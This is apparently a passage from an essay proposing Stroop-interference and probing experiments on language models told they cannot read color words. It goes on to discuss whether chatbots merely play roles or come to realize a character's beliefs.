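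For the proposed experiment, researchers would describe a color word in clashing ink and ask for the ink color. They would measure interference as Wang does, comparing color words with neutral words such as KNIFE, under these conditions:

- no instruction about the words
- the suggestion that the words are meaningless symbols from a language the model doesn't know
- a request to answer as someone who can't read the words would
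- an instruction to ignore the words
- real nonsense strings in place of the words, with no instruction

The nonsense strings are equivalent to a real stimulus. Teker and colleagues have shown that this control works in CLIP, which matched the true ink color for about 78 percent of scrambled words but only about 20 percent of color words that clashed with the ink.

To test whether a word's meaning is still there, researchers need a probe that detects the meaning and not just which word is in the text, because the activations always carry the word's identity. They could train it to detect "something blue" from words such as SKY and SEA, then test it on BLUE. They would need to train it with and without instructions, so that it didn't just detect whether the model was following them. If the probe still found the meaning, they could replace the activations it reads with those from the nonsense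 strings and see whether the interference disappeared.

If the model says it can't read the words, but the probe still finds their meaning in the activations and they interfere as much as before, the suggestion has changed only the report. If the probe still finds the meaning but the words interfere less, the result matches the best reading of the human evidence, which is that people still recognize the words but are less influenced by them when they answer. If the meaning disappears from the activations and the words stop interfering, the model is closer to word blindness than any hypnotized person has been shown to be. If the probe finds no meaning but the words still interfere, the probe has missed something.

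### Whose states are they?

These results would bear on a dispute over whether chatbots are best understood as playing roles. According to Sturgeon and colleagues, Murray Shanahan and colleagues argued in 2023 that they are, and that we shouldn't attribute human-like mental states to them. On this view, when a model playing Darwin writes that he believes in the aether, we learn about the character, not the network. Shanahan and his colleagues on the conversation study interpret its reversals in the same way.

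Sturgeon and colleagues distinguish between a model that merely plays a role and one that has realized it. They take the distinction from the philosopher David Chalmers, who in 2025 discussed what we are talking to when we talk to a language model. An actor can play an angry king without being angry, but if the performance makes him angry, he has realized that part of the role.

If the meaning of the words stayed readable in the network and kept interfering while the character claimed not to understand them, the character's ignorance would not be a state of the network, which would support the role-play view in this case. If the meaning disappeared and stopped interfering, the network would be unable to use the words while the instruction lasted, and it would be reasonable to say that the character's ignorance had become a state of the network. Neither result would show whether the network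 experiences anything, because a machine can fail to use a word without experiencing anything.

A model could actually have some of a character's states and only act out the others. For example, a system prompt shifted a model slightly toward Darwin's false beliefs without shifting it away from the modern truths he would have rejected. So the question is which of the character's states the network shares, and how fully.

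A brief state isn't necessarily role-play. A posthypnotic suggestion can come and go on a cue, and we don't conclude from that alone that the person was pretending. The same caution applies to the truth score's swings in the scripted argument about consciousness, which look like role-play partly because they were so brief. A better criterion is how much else the state affects, including whether the model reasons from the belief and defends it. By that criterion, the evidence that a persona changes the model is weak but not zero. The models that Sturgeon and colleagues fine-tuned on a character had about a 7 percent chance of defending a false belief with a low truth score and a 27 percent chance of defending one with a high score.

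The role-play view can also be taken too far. A network that plays Darwin well must represent what Darwin believed, so something in its activations corresponds to the character's beliefs. The dispute is over whether the network uses those beliefs as its own information about the world or only to predict what Darwin would say.

Claims about a character's feelings are much harder to test than claims about its beliefs. Researchers built the neurologic pain signature from brain scans of people whose pain ratings they had good reason to trust, because they had applied the heat themselves. For a model that writes "I am in pain", we have no trusted reports to train such a measure on and no stimulus known to cause it pain.
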